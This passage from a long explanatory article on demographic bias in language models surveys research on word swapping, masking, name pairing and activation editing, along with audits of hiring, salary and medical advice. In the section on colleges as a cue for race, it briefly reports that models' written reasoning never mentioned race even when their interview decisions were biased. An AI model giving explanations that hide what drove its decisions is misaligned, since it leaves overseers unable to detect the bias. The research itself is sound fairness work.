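But insults are also real evidence that a comment is toxic, and a classifier trained without them might miss some abuse. Accuracy on real comments fell only slightly, from 98.4% to 98.1%. However, overall accuracy is a poor measure of missed abuse if most comments are harmless, and the false positive rate doesn't measure it at all. Anyone using the method for moderation would need to measure the share of abusive comments it catches.

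Panda and colleagues acknowledge several other limits:

- They tested only classification. The loss of information could matter more in other tasks, such as writing text.
- Counting shared appearances misses a proxy that stands in for a demographic term instead of appearing beside it.
- The method scores single words, so it misses phrases that suggest a group only as a whole.
- It can't distinguish "gay" as an identity from "gay" as an insult.
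- All the results come from BERT, which dates from 2018.

### Recovering the group from applications

More recent experiments have also looked for remaining cues in texts that affect people's careers. Alexander, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters*, studied 8,992 letters for applicants to a US training programme in anaesthesiology. They masked the names and changed every male term to its female counterpart, so that all the letters seemed to be about women. They then trained three models to guess the applicants' real gender.

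The best accuracy was 68%, similar to the result for biographies, but always guessing "male" would have scored 69% because that share of the letters were for men. Alexander and colleagues therefore place more weight on the macro F1 score, which counts both genders equally, and report that the models did better than chance. Retraining the models without the words that best predicted gender, such as "emotional" and "humanitarian", lowered this score by at most 2.7%. Many of the words that affected the guesses were ordinary, including "support", "research" and "anesthesia", and it would be impractical to mask "anesthesia" in letters for anaesthetists.

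Cues in résumés can be much stronger. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 résumés without names for jobs in Singapore, then made 4,000 versions that differed only in languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. Language models identified the intended ethnicity and gender with F1 scores above 0.9 out of 1. Gemini 3 Flash could identify ethnicity from the languages alone, and gender from hobbies and activities. When 18 models compared or scored the résumés, they tended to favour the versions written to suggest Chinese and Caucasian men.

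These cues were deliberate stereotypes, such as baking for women and building computers for men, so the scores measure how well models use obvious hints. *Beyond the Name* (2026) describes a test that varied how obvious the hints were and kept the listed languages the same. Overall, the models identified the intended group 75.7% of the time. Every model was always right with the strongest hints, but accuracy with the faintest ranged from 8.6% to 69.0%. How much a résumé reveals without a name therefore depends heavily on both the résumé and the model.

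### A college as a cue for race

Some cues are too relevant to remove. Employers usually want to know where an applicant studied, but in the United States a college can also suggest race. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added membership in a college's alumni network to anonymised résumés. The college was either Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or Georgetown or Emory, which are predominantly White. Four models then decided whether to interview the applicant for a job at Meta. Their prompts included the company's description of its culture and an instruction not to discriminate.

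All four models favoured the applicants with ties to a historically Black college. Averaged over four versions of the instruction, the gap in interview rates was 2.3 percentage points for Gemma-2 27B, 2.6 for Gemma-3 27B, and 7.6 for both Gemma-3 12B and Mistral Small 24B. In related tests that signalled race through applicants' names, Karvonen and Marks searched the written reasoning of several commercial models for mentions of race or gender and found none, even where the decisions were biased, so reading the models' explanations would not have revealed the bias.

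Their remedy leaves the résumé alone and edits the model's internal activity while it reads. It resembles the method of Bolukbasi and colleagues, but works on every layer of a language model instead of on fixed word vectors. The researchers first compare the model's average activity on texts about Black and White people, which gives a direction **u** for race. They then shift each activity vector **v** along that direction to the midpoint *b* between the two groups:

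**v′** = **v** − (**v**·**u** − *b*)**u**.

They do the same for gender. This reduced the college gap to about one point or less in three models, and reversed it to about two points in Gemma-3 12B. A college can signal prestige or region as well as race. But the direction for race came from separate texts that didn't involve these colleges, so the edit's success suggests that race was at least part of the cause.

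The edit can have side effects. After the edit, Gemma-3 12B accepted about 69% of the applicants, up from 54%, and its score on a general knowledge test fell by 3.7 points. The other three models lost at most 1.1 points on that test.

### The topic of a conversation

What people say earlier in a conversation can also affect the advice a chatbot gives them. Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, took more than 34,000 real conversations whose participants had described themselves in a survey. They added questions to the end of each conversation, such as what salary to ask for in a particular job, and recorded the answers of three models with 8 to 27 billion parameters.

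The recommended salaries differed slightly between groups. Where the difference was statistically significant, the gap between the groups furthest apart averaged $342 and never exceeded $883. Recommendations could differ by up to $20,000 between individual conversations.

These figures are not quite comparable, because averages of large groups vary less than individual cases. A fairer comparison uses the difference in recommended salary between pairs of users. The table gives the average difference for Gemma 3 12B.

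| | Same topic | Different topics |
|---|---|---|
| Same group | $1,483 | $1,677 |
| Different groups | $1,508 | $1,681 |

Changing the topic adds $173 to $194 to the difference, while changing the group adds only $4 to $25. Most of the difference remains even when both are the same, possibly because the topics here were broad, with only 22 categories. In the other set of conversations, which had 560 narrower topics, a statistical model based on topic and other features explained 78% of the variation in Llama's salary advice. Llama recommended higher salaries in conversations that discussed luxury travel and lower ones in those that discussed budgets or looking for work.

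The models don't seem to work out who the user is and then adjust their advice. When the researchers asked a larger model, Kimi K2.6, to guess seven characteristics of users from their conversations, it did better than always naming the most common group for only two, gender and proficiency in English. These results are much worse than the near-perfect scores on the résumés in Tan and colleagues' study, probably because real conversations seldom contain such obvious hints.

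A topic can still act as a proxy. Younger users were more likely to talk about looking for work, which helps explain why they received slightly lower salary recommendations. Users in Europe and the Americas talked more about pets, and the models more often told people who talked about pets to see a doctor. When Neplenbroek and colleagues added topic to their statistical model, the influence of demographic characteristics fell by about 15%, so topic accounts for only part of the group differences.

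Masking is of little use here because removing the topic would remove most of the conversation. An instruction to ignore the user's characteristics reduced the differences only for political questions. The experiment was also partly artificial, because the researchers attached the same questions to conversations about unrelated subjects. Someone who asks about a salary after discussing their own career may get different advice for good reason.

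### When to swap and when to mask

*FairFlow* (2024) describes swapping as evening out the demographic words around neutral ones. This changes what a model learns about groups only if the neutral words stay. If a trainer masks both the pronoun and the occupation in "She is a surgeon", the model learns nothing from that sentence about who can be a surgeon.

Swapping is therefore the better choice for a general language model, which has to write and answer questions about surgeons without treating them as male by default. It is also better if the worry is that a classifier's predictions depend on the pronoun itself. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that swapping the gendered words in biographies changed between 4.6% and 12.2% of predictions, depending on the classifier. Training on swapped copies with the same labels teaches a classifier to ignore the pronoun.

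Masking limits what a decision may depend on. In the surgeon example, swapping would leave the gap at nine points, because the classifier would still treat "yoga" as a sign that someone isn't a surgeon. If the word were masked in the training text, the classifier couldn't learn that association, and the gap would shrink or disappear. A pretrained model might still infer something from related words such as "pilates", so the trainer would have to measure the gap again.

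This makes masking suitable for a classifier with one narrow task, provided that the masked words have little to do with the right answer. Doing yoga, for example, has nothing to do with surgical skill. But a slur in a comment or "software" in an engineer's biography is useful evidence, and masking it makes the classifier less accurate. Choosing a masking threshold cannot settle whether it is unfair to use such evidence when it also correlates with a demographic group.

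A developer could combine the two methods by using them at different stages, training a language model on swapped text and then masking proxy words when fine-tuning it to screen applications. Panda and colleagues did not include swapping in their comparisons, so their results don't show whether the combination would work better than masking alone. Using both on the same text would be self-defeating, because masking would remove the words whose associations the swap is meant to change.

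Editing a model's internal activity is an alternative when a cue, such as an applicant's college, is too relevant to mask. Karvonen and Marks say their edit aims to keep race and gender from influencing a decision, but that the model may still connect "nurse" with stereotypes about caregiving. A model edited this way could decide fairly whom to interview and still write stories in which every nurse is a woman.

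## Should personal names be swapped?

Anyone designing a method that swaps "she" and "he" also has to decide whether to swap names like "Mary". Names are proxy words by the contradiction test, but Qian and colleagues swap them, citing three earlier studies as evidence that associations with names "benefit from counterfactual augmentation".

That reason depends on whether swapping names is useful, rather than on what names mean. In principle, there would be just as good a reason to swap occupations, such as "surgeon" with "nurse", if doing so made a model fairer.

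### Why names and occupations come out differently

Word counts show that the two cases differ in practice. Suppose every "she" in the earlier corpus of 200 sentences about nurses and surgeons is called Mary and every "he" is called John. The table shows the odds ratios after adding one altered copy of each sentence.

| Words swapped in the copies | Pronoun and occupation | Name and occupation |
|---|---|---|
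| No copies added | 36 | 36 |
| Pronoun | 1 | 36 |
| Pronoun and name | 1 | 1 |
| Pronoun, name and occupation | about 32 | about 32 |

If only the pronoun changes, "Mary" still appears mostly with "nurse", so a model can still learn the stereotype from the name. Swapping the name as well is useful because it removes that link. Swapping the occupation too is not useful, because it brings the stereotype back.

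Whether to swap names depends on which association the trainer wants to break. Here the trainer wants to break the association between people and their work, and a name, like a pronoun, identifies the person. Someone who wanted a model to stop assuming that everyone called Mary is a woman would keep the name and swap only the pronoun. The exception for names is therefore less arbitrary than it looks, because it still changes one end of an association and keeps the other. But it does mean that trainers can't decide which words to swap from dictionary definitions alone.

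### How to pair names

Lu and colleagues leave words unchanged when they refer to a named person. Hall Maudslay and colleagues swap both these words and the name, so a sentence about Tom becomes one about a woman, with matching pronouns.

They took their names from US Social Security records, which list the first names and genders of card applicants born after 1879. A name's partner has to match it in both frequency and how strongly it is tied to one gender. Matching on frequency alone might pair "Taylor", which both men and women use, with "John". A sentence about a man called Taylor would then become one about a man called John, leaving his gender unchanged. Matching only on the strength of the gender tie might pair "James" with the much rarer "Sybil". "Sybil" would then appear almost entirely in sentences originally written about men, and would become a new sign of male contexts.

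The solution is to treat each name as a point on a graph. Let *p* be the number of people with the name who belong to its more common gender, and *s* the number who belong to the other. The distance between a male name *i* and a female name *j* is

*d*(*i*, *j*) = √[(*p*ᵢ − *p*ⱼ)² + (*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ)²].

A standard algorithm, the Hungarian method, then finds the set of pairs with the smallest total distance. For example, a name held by 50,000 men and 500 women would be a good match for one held by 49,000 women and 600 men, but a poor match for one held by 49,000 women and 20,000 men. Hall Maudslay and colleagues paired the 2,500 most frequent names of each gender. They used software that recognises names in context to distinguish names such as Rose and Mark from the ordinary words. In their preferred version, they made the swaps in a random half of the documents.

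### What swapping names added

The method was tested on word vectors trained on newspaper text and on Wikipedia. The table uses two word-association tests to compare the versions that add altered copies of the text. A score of 0 means no stereotype, and a negative score means a reversed one.

| Test and corpus | Original text | Gendered words swapped | Gendered words swapped unless they refer to a named person | Gendered words and names swapped |
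|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art and maths, newspapers | 1.32 | 0.67 | 1.16 | −0.49 |
| Arts and sciences, newspapers | 1.50 | 1.05 | 1.46 | 0.34 |
| Art and maths, Wikipedia | 1.64 | 1.58 | 1.52 | 1.06 |
| Arts and sciences, Wikipedia | 1.51 | 1.66 | 1.57 | 1.54 |

In newspaper text, exempting named people from swapping lost most of its benefit. Swapping names as well increased the benefit considerably, although it overcorrected slightly in the first test. On Wikipedia, swapping names helped in one test and made little difference in the other. These tests represent gender with words such as "he" and "daughter", so swapping names evidently affected more than the names themselves. Hall Maudslay and colleagues report an average score across all their tests of 0.95 for their preferred version and 1.39 for the best version without name swapping.

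A third test represents gender with names such as "John" and "Amy" and measures their association with careers and family. In newspaper text, the score fell only from 1.74 to 1.45, although one might expect this test to show the largest improvement.

Swapping names also made stereotyped words less likely to group by gender, a pattern that Gonen and Goldberg had found remained after other corrections. A measure of how closely the groups matched the words' original gender leanings fell by 58% for newspaper text and 39% for Wikipedia. As a control, the researchers gave the same 5,000 names to the vector-editing method of Bolukbasi and colleagues. The measure then fell by only 11% and 1%, so a longer word list can't explain the improvement.

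A likely explanation is that unswapped names connect the words around them. If "Mary" appears near both "nurse" and "pink", the two words share a neighbour even after pronouns are balanced. Swapping names weakens this connection, but others remain. After names were swapped in Wikipedia text, a classifier could still recover the original leaning of 88.9% of the most biased words.

Swapping names can also make the text read better, since a biography of "Laura" that continues with "he" is odd. *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation* measures this by perplexity (lower is better). Biographies scored 56.6 originally, 72.8 after a swap without names and 59.8 after a swap with them. But for online comments, including names made the score slightly worse (109.5 instead of 104.6). The swap also leaves mismatches when the word list is incomplete. One biography became "Anthony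 discovered his passion for programming after teaching herself some Python", because the list lacked "herself".

### How much a first name reveals

The evidence from Hall Maudslay and colleagues concerns gender. They suggested that swapping names might reduce racial bias too, but warned that finding pairs of names could be difficult. PANDA swaps names to change a person's race, though names are much less reliable for this than for changing gender.

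In *Demographic aspects of first names*, Tzioumis (2018) used about 2.7 million names from US mortgage applications, which record the applicant's race and ethnicity, to list the share of applicants in each of six groups for 4,250 first names. Tzioumis then looked up the names of 20,000 applicants from another dataset in this list. Most White applicants had a name with a White share above 85%, and half of the Hispanic applicants had a name with a Hispanic share of at least 65%. But most Black applicants had a name with a Black share below 20%, which means that the name mostly belonged to people of other groups.

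The data exaggerate this somewhat. *Avoiding bias when inferring race using name-based approaches* (2022) finds that the list over-represents White and Asian people and under-represents Black and Hispanic people relative to the US census. Suppose that Black people make up 5% of the applicants but 12% of the population (the figures are invented). A name with a Black share of 20% among applicants would then have a share of about 39% in the population, assuming applicants have the same names as other members of their group. Most people with the name would still not be Black. There is a larger list drawn from voter records, but *Race and ethnicity data for first, middle, and surnames* (2023) points out that nobody can check whether either list represents the country, because the census publishes no first names.

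A list of distinctively Black names such as "Lakisha" therefore covers only a minority of Black people. Swapping those names balances the contexts in which they appear but may leave most text about Black people unchanged.

### The case against treating names as demographic terms

*Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024) argues that researchers rely too readily on names as signs of gender and race. What a name suggests depends on where and when people use it. "Andrea" and "Nicola" are usually boys' names in Italy and girls' names in Germany. Many Chinese names don't indicate gender once written in the Roman alphabet. Gender-neutral names are becoming more popular in the United States and Israel. In southern India, names often indicate caste, which isn't one of PANDA's axes.

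People also get their names for reasons that a list can't capture. Some Chinese people adopt a Western name for work, and colonial governments forced Western names on Indigenous people. In one survey that Gautam and colleagues cite, half of the gender-nonconforming respondents who had changed their name chose a gender-neutral one.

They also describe an evaluation that checked tools for guessing gender or race from names against what nearly 20,000 authors of social science articles reported about themselves. Overall error rates ranged from 4.6% to 86%, depending on the tool. Tools for race and ethnicity misclassified people who identified as Black, Filipino, or Middle Eastern and North African 55–75% of the time, but White, Chinese and Korean people less than 10% of the time.

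These findings count most against guessing real people's identities, which Gautam and colleagues call unacceptable. They accept experiments that show a model associates "Marius" with "he", since the conclusion is about the model. They find it only marginally acceptable to draw conclusions about gender bias from imaginary people with supposedly female names, because this reinforces the idea that names determine gender.

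Swapping names in training text seems closest to the marginal case. The trainer doesn't need to know the gender of any real Anthony, but each time "Laura … she" is replaced with "Anthony … he", the model gets another example in which an Anthony is a man. A method that makes the model less likely to treat nurses as female can therefore make it more likely to treat an Anthony as male, which doesn't help a woman or non-binary person with that name.

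PANDA shows that the demographic meaning of a name can be uncertain even to people who read it in context. Crowdworkers used their own judgment to decide which names carried demographic information. Qian and colleagues give the example of a worker who must rewrite a passage so that "Malcolm" refers to an African American. Some workers might keep the name because Malcolm could already be Black, while others might replace it. The researchers accepted both answers and don't report how often each occurred.

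The disagreement matters because the perturber learned from these rewrites. When it is told to make Malcolm a Black person, keeping the name and changing it both match some of its training examples. The replacement names may also reflect the workers' ideas of what a Black person's name sounds like. Qian and colleagues suggest a later round of rule-based name swapping to remove such biases, but leave it to future work.

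### Is a name the same as a stated group?

Testers often put a name in a prompt to suggest a person's race or gender instead of stating it. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, used 14.8 million prompts to test whether names have much the same effect as direct statements.

Their questions ask for advice about health, salaries or the law, and were chosen so that the right answer doesn't depend on the user's race or gender. Before each question, they added either the user's name, such as Tyrone, or a direct statement that the user is, for example, a Black male. Other versions used an earlier conversation or rewrote the question in African American Vernacular English. The names came from three lists, each with 50 names for Black men, Black women, White men and White women. They tested Llama 3.1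 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2.

The researchers separately showed the models the same prompts and asked whether the user was Black, White or of unknown race. The table gives the share of prompts with a Black cue for which the model answered "Black".

| Cue | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated race | 99.4% | 65.1% | 99.3% |
| Name (range over three lists) | 4.7–11.2% | 0% | 8.6–35.6% |
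| Dialect | 14.5% | 0% | 9.7% |
| Earlier conversation | 0.1–1.7% | 0% | 0.2% |

The choice of names changed GPT-5.2's answers. It answered "Black" for 35.6% of the prompts with names from the voter-record list, which includes "Jamarion" and "Tyquan", and for 11.9% of those with names from Tzioumis's list, which includes "Percy" and "Rufus".

Tonneau and colleagues also measured how much each cue shifted the model's answers from those it gave without any cue. The shifts caused by Black and White names had a correlation of about 0.99, so most of a name's effect was the same for both races, perhaps because any added line changes the answers a little. For users of the same race, the shifts caused by names and by direct statements had a correlation of about 0.84, which is therefore weak evidence that the two are interchangeable. The correlations are also partly due to the method, because the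 researchers measured every shift from the same baseline answers, and chance variation in the baseline affects all the shifts alike.

The choice of cue can change an audit's conclusion. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task the researchers examined, at least one cue favoured Black users while another favoured White users, with confidence intervals that didn't overlap. The differences were modest, with average outcomes for Black users between 8% lower and 8% higher than for White users. Names usually showed little or no racial difference, while direct statements and dialect often showed one. Names seldom disagreed with the majority of cues, but three of the seven or eight cues in each comparison were lists of names, so names strongly influenced what the majority was.

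Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, using about 10.5 million responses from seven models. For each cue, they tested for differences by gender, race or age across eight tasks, making 24 comparisons. Names in the system prompt (the background instructions a model receives before the conversation) produced a significant difference in 1 of the 24 comparisons. Direct statements in the user's message did so in 20, and real conversation histories did so in 9, though the topics of those histories can themselves affect the advice.

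Direct statements are not necessarily a better test, because users seldom mention their race before an unrelated question, and Weeber and colleagues suggest that a model may take such a statement as a request for a tailored answer. Testing with direct statements may therefore exaggerate the bias that occurs in ordinary use, even though it may reveal bias that a test with names would miss.

Sometimes neither an explicit label nor a name has a detectable effect. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, gave models descriptions of patients in pain and indicated race and sex either directly or through a name. In their larger study, of 17 models, none of the 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction for the number of tests. They recommend using several names per group, because with only one, a tester can't tell whether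 an effect comes from the group or from that particular name.

The effect of a name also differs between models, as it did between older and newer models in the hiring experiment by Gao and colleagues. The main evidence for swapping names in training comes from word vectors built in 2019, and the benefit may be different for current models.

For gender, the case for swapping a name whenever its pronoun changes is still good. It keeps the text coherent and prevents the model from learning gender associations from "Mary" that it no longer learns from "she". For race, the case is weaker. English pronouns don't indicate race and writers seldom state it, so a name may be the only word available to swap, but most names are weak evidence of race. A trainer could test the benefit by preparing the same corpus with and without the name swaps. A tester can more simply report results for names and for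 direct statements of race separately, instead of treating either as the effect of race.

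## Do colours, nationalities, job titles and body words count as demographic?

Like names, some colours, nationalities and body words are hard to classify. "White" can describe a person or a shirt, many people take "Australian" as a clue to race, and "pregnant" describes a body. The contradiction test helps with some of these words, but only once the reader knows which sense the writer meant. A program that rewrites millions of sentences often fails to identify that sense.

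### Pink

"Pink" is a proxy word that people associate with women and girls by convention. In the early twentieth century, some American shops and trade papers recommended pink for boys and blue for girls, although historians disagree about how common this advice was.

The convention's age doesn't weaken the case for leaving "pink" unchanged. Neither does its strength, because a stronger stereotype makes an example such as "He wore a pink coat" more useful. A trainer who also changed the colour would have to pick a male counterpart such as "blue", and the same list entry would change "a pink sunset" to "a blue sunset".

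### Black and white

"Black" and "white" are harder because each can name a race or a colour. Qian and colleagues show that a program that ignores the difference can change "the person was wearing a white shirt" to "the person was wearing an Asian shirt". In a sentence about chess, a white pawn attacking a black bishop becomes black, so it attacks a piece on its own side. If a model's answer changes after such an edit, the tester can't tell whether the model is biased or is responding to the sentence's new meaning.

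One solution is to leave "black" and "white" off the list of words to change. According to Qian and colleagues, Ma and colleagues did this in 2021 for Dynaboard, a platform for evaluating language models, because the words so often refer to colours. This prevents "a black shirt" from becoming "an Asian shirt", but it also means that "a Black lawyer" never becomes "a white lawyer". The method can then switch between these two groups only by changing names, and most names are weak evidence of race.

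Another solution is to have people read each passage. Crowdworkers can tell a white shirt from a white man, so PANDA includes both words. One worker, asked to change the race in the snippet 'A "black Austin Powers?"', wrote 'An "Asian Austin Powers?"'. The perturber also chose "Asian" but kept the "A", a kind of slip that Qian and colleagues criticise in rule-based programs.

The workers' judgement doesn't fully carry over to the training of FairBERTa, though. Nobody could read 160GB of text, so software picks the words to change from a list. The perturber learned mostly from snippets in which a person had already confirmed that the word was demographic, so it had few chances to learn to leave "white" unchanged in a phrase like "white shirt". Qian and colleagues write that it can identify the right words, but they report no separate test on ambiguous colours.

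Unlike Ma and colleagues, Demir and colleagues swap "black" and "white" wherever they occur, except in fixed phrases such as "Black Friday", "White House" and "white wine", and in quotations, computer code and addresses. In advice to "a Black entrepreneur" about what to do before Black Friday, their program changes "a Black entrepreneur" to "a White entrepreneur" but keeps "Black Friday".

Under these rules, a white shirt becomes a black shirt, which changes the meaning but still makes sense. The chess sentence also still makes sense, because both colours change and the black pawn now attacks a white bishop. This works only because the program handles two races. With six, as in PANDA, "white" has five possible replacements, four of which are not colours.

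The weak point of the swap is its list of exceptions. About half the prompts that Demir and colleagues apply it to during training come from a health dataset, and "white blood cells" would become "black blood cells" unless the list protected that phrase. They decided against having a language model judge each case because the swap program has to process every answer their model produces in training. They thought a language model would cost too much and might introduce demographic changes of its own.

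### Managers and manageresses

A gender swap turns "policewoman" into "policeman" because the word specifies a gender, but it leaves "surgeon" as it is. But Hall Maudslay and colleagues criticised pairs such as "manager" and "manageress", because pairing them treats "manager", a neutral word, as male.

Such pairs still appear in newer work. *De-amplifying Bias from Differential Privacy in Language Model Fine-tuning* (Srivastava, Mardziel and colleagues, 2024) uses 124 male and 124 female words, and pairs "manager" with "manageress", "poet" with "poetess" and "governor" with "matron". With this list, "She was elected governor" becomes "He was elected matron". The paper also has a list of occupations it describes as gender-neutral, which includes "manager" and "poet". Both words therefore count as male when the program rewrites text and as neutral when the researchers measure bias.

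Measures of bias generally need two separate kinds of word list. *Fairness and Bias in Multimodal AI* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual arrangement, in which researchers measure how strongly a set of words such as "dad" and "man" is associated with a set such as "engineer" and "doctor". A word in both sets is associated with itself. Srivastava and colleagues also use their list of gendered words to select test sentences with at least five male or five female words, so "governor" and "poet" count as male even in a sentence about a woman.

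The table compares the pairing with two alternatives. The starting data are the 90 sentences from the earlier example in which "he" is a manager and the 20 in which "she" is, plus 10 in which "she" is a manageress. The last three rows give the counts after adding one swapped copy of every sentence.

| Treatment | he, manager | she, manager | he, manageress | she, manageress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
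| Original corpus | 90 | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| "Manager" and "manageress" as a pair | 100 | 20 | 20 | 100 |
| "Manager" kept, "manageress" changed to "manager" for men | 120 | 110 | 0 | 10 |
| Every "manageress" changed to "manager" before the swap | 120 | 120 | 0 | 0 |

Pairing "manager" with "manageress" leaves "manager" five times as common with "he" as with "she". Treating "manager" as neutral almost balances it. A small gap remains because "She is a manageress" becomes "He is a manager", which swaps back to "She is a manager". The proof requires the second swap to restore the original text. Removing "manageress" before swapping closes the gap but deletes a word that some writers chose on purpose.

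Despite its odd pairs, the list helped limit bias. Srivastava and colleagues found that differential privacy, which adds noise during training so that a model reveals little about any single record, made small language models more biased. The increase in bias was smaller when they supplemented more of the training text with swapped copies. The correlation was −0.97 for the balance of male and female words in the output and −0.73 for the association between gender and occupations, though each figure rests on only five levels of swapping. Pairs like "manager" and "manageress" make up a small part of the list, so the result is weak evidence about the harm they do.

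### Job titles in Spanish

A Spanish job title such as "ingeniero" combines a proxy word (the stem) with a demographic term (the ending), so a swap changes only the ending. *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology* gives the sentence "El ingeniero alemán es muy experto" ("The German engineer is very skilled"), which becomes "La ingeniera alemana es muy experta". The swap changes four of the six words but keeps the engineer's profession, nationality and skill.

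The researchers' program first analyses the grammar of a sentence and changes the gender of one noun. It then estimates which other words must agree with that noun and writes their new forms. In Spanish, 90% of the other words came out in the right form, and in Hebrew 87%. These figures are high partly because most words in a sentence don't need to change. Of the words that did need to change, the program found about 74% in Spanish and 62% in Hebrew.

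The researchers tested whether the endings matter by training language models on Wikipedia text with and without swapped copies. The table shows the log probability that the Spanish model gave to the beginning of a sentence. A number closer to zero means a more probable phrase.

| Phrase | Original text | Gendered nouns swapped, other words unchanged | All endings changed to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
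| el ingeniero bueno (the good male engineer) | −27.6 | −27.8 | −28.5 |
| la ingeniera buena (the good female engineer) | −31.3 | −31.6 | −30.5 |
| el ingeniera bueno (ungrammatical) | −32.2 | −27.1 | −33.5 |

The crude swap left the gap between the male and the female engineer unchanged and made the ungrammatical phrase the most probable of the three. With the right endings, the gap shrank from 3.7 to 2.0. Across Spanish, Hebrew, French and Italian, the full method reduced stereotyping by an average factor of 2.5, but by only 1.2 in Italian.

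In Spanish, "alemán" can mean a German man or the German language, and the program can't distinguish the two, just as an English word list can't distinguish a white man from a white shirt. The program may also change "él es un ingeniero y escritor" ("he is an engineer and a writer") so that the engineer becomes a woman and the writer stays a man. This is because two nouns joined by "and" don't have to share a gender, and the program doesn't detect that both refer to one person.

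### Nationality as a stand-in for race

Australians can be of any race, so "Australian" is at most a proxy for race. But one of PANDA's crowdworkers marked it as a race word in a review that calls a film "more naturalistic than its Australian counterpart". The word describes a film there, not a person, and changing it to "Black" would also imply that nobody can be both Black and Australian.

Qian and colleagues count this as an error and say such errors were relatively common. They blame the strong and often stereotypical associations between nationality and race, which untrained workers find hard to set aside. The annotation screen may have added to the problem, because its sample text mentions "a young Nepalese family" and the worker is asked to pick the race or ethnicity that "Nepalese" refers to.

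In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, a 2021 inventory of pitfalls in datasets for testing fairness, Blodgett and colleagues describe a related problem with mismatched categories. A tester can compare Australians with Nepalese people, or Black people with white people. But if one version of a sentence has "Australian" and the other has "Black", the test compares a nationality with a race, and nobody can tell which difference the model reacted to.

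Nationality can also be a demographic category in its own right. Srivastava and colleagues mention tests that put "Algerian", "American" or "Spanish" into the same sentence about a man's work and compare what a model writes next. Such swaps work in short test sentences that contain nothing else about the country, but in ordinary text other details may not fit the new nationality. If "Australian" becomes "Nepalese" in "the Australian prime minister flew home to Canberra", the sentence is probably false, and the trainer would have to change the city too.

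PANDA's racial categories follow the US census, which classes people of Arab descent as White. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that this is contentious. A worker who marked "Egyptian" as a race word would have to choose between the census definition and their own.

### Ages and stages of life

An age given as a number is clearly demographic, since someone who is eleven can't be an adult. But a program can't simply add "eleven" to its list, because it may also be the number of players in a football team.

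PANDA includes ages because people chose the words. In one snippet the narrator is about to turn eleven and boasts of being a match for "most boys my age". A crowdworker asked to move the narrator into the 18 to 44 age group changed "eleven" to "eighteen" but left "boys" unchanged. The perturber's version was more consistent, since it made the narrator twenty and also changed "boys" to "men".

Other facts in a text often depend on a person's age. Another snippet describes a two-year-old granddaughter who looked cute in a college T-shirt and whose parents were students there from 2003 to 2007. A worker who had to make her an adult left her age unchanged. The experts who later checked the data called this a mistake. It is an understandable one, because a grown woman fits badly with her parents' dates. Changing her gender would have meant changing only a few pronouns and nouns.

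Only some words for stages of life count as demographic. "Toddler" and "teenager" do, because they name an age, and they should change with it. "Retired" and "student" only suggest an age, since a footballer may retire at 35 and a student may be 70, so they are proxy words and stay when the age changes. A swap could therefore produce a retired teacher of 30, which is possible but rare.

Reusing a list for a different demographic axis is also risky. Srivastava and colleagues' list of gender-neutral occupations includes both "student" and "teenager". That does little harm in a study of gender, where either word can refer to a person of any gender. In a study of age, the list would treat "teenager", a demographic term, as a job.

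### Pregnancy and body words

Readers disagree about whether "the pregnant patient is a man" is a contradiction. Someone who defines a man by his body will say it is, while someone who counts transgender men as men will say it describes a real, if uncommon, situation. The case resembles "maid", except that the disagreement is about "man" and not about "pregnant", the word being tested.

PANDA's procedure changes the words for a person's gender but leaves body words as they are, so "she was seven months pregnant" would become "he was seven months pregnant". Several annotators and early readers asked about such sentences. Qian and colleagues kept them in the dataset to include transgender people, and added that the sentences seemed rare, based on an informal look at samples.

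Leaving "uterus" unchanged when the person's gender changes is consistent with how PANDA treats other words, and it avoids the need for a male counterpart. But training on such text weakens a link between body and gender that has a biological basis, and a medical model may need that link. Changing the organ too is no better, because a disease of the ovaries isn't a disease of the prostate. For testing, it is safest to leave such cases out, as the audit of emergency triage did.

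Rewriters can also add references to the body that the original doesn't contain. In one snippet a girl "finally beat her parents (father) into submission". A worker who had to make the father non-binary or unspecified wrote "non-birthing parent". "Parent" would have been enough, and the longer phrase makes explicit that this parent did not give birth, which the original leaves to inference. It also doesn't match the style of the rest of the sentence.

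Most body words are harmless, and some help the reader. Qian and colleagues discuss a rewritten sentence in which "they" have a dagger "pressed against their throat". Readers can tell from the singular "throat" that "they" refers to one person.

### Phrases in which a swap coins a slur

Even when the context shows that "white" refers to race, replacing it can cause problems. A film review in PANDA complains about "every clichéd white-trash situation imaginable". A worker would be right to mark "white" here, but the rewrite uses "black-trash", which is a new slur against a different group. In another case, "white supremacy" became "cherokee supremacy", which turns a historically oppressed people into oppressors.

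A reader couldn't work out the meanings of these phrases from the separate words. A program that changes one word at a time will therefore go wrong even if it identifies the sense of that word correctly. It has to leave the whole phrase unchanged, as Demir and colleagues do with "White House". Leaving "white trash" unchanged keeps an existing insult in the training text but doesn't add a new one.

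Qian and colleagues first looked for harmful rewrites with an automatic toxicity classifier, but it mostly flagged explicit passages that were good examples, such as one about a bloody and scarred face. They then reviewed the changed phrases by hand, chose 50 that coined a slur or cast an oppressed group as the oppressor, and removed the 43 examples that contained them. They expect others remain. Although these were a tiny fraction of the 98,583 examples, a perturber that has learned to replace "white" with another race could produce the same phrases in a much larger corpus.

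### Who decides?

Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted their words themselves. A word list, many crowdworkers and a few experts all influenced which words counted as demographic in PANDA, and each could miss things that the others might have caught.

The list of 785 terms, which includes names that Ma and colleagues had collected, helped to determine which passages the workers saw. Software gave each snippet the score

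(*m*₀ × number of named entities + *m*₁ × number of listed terms) / length,

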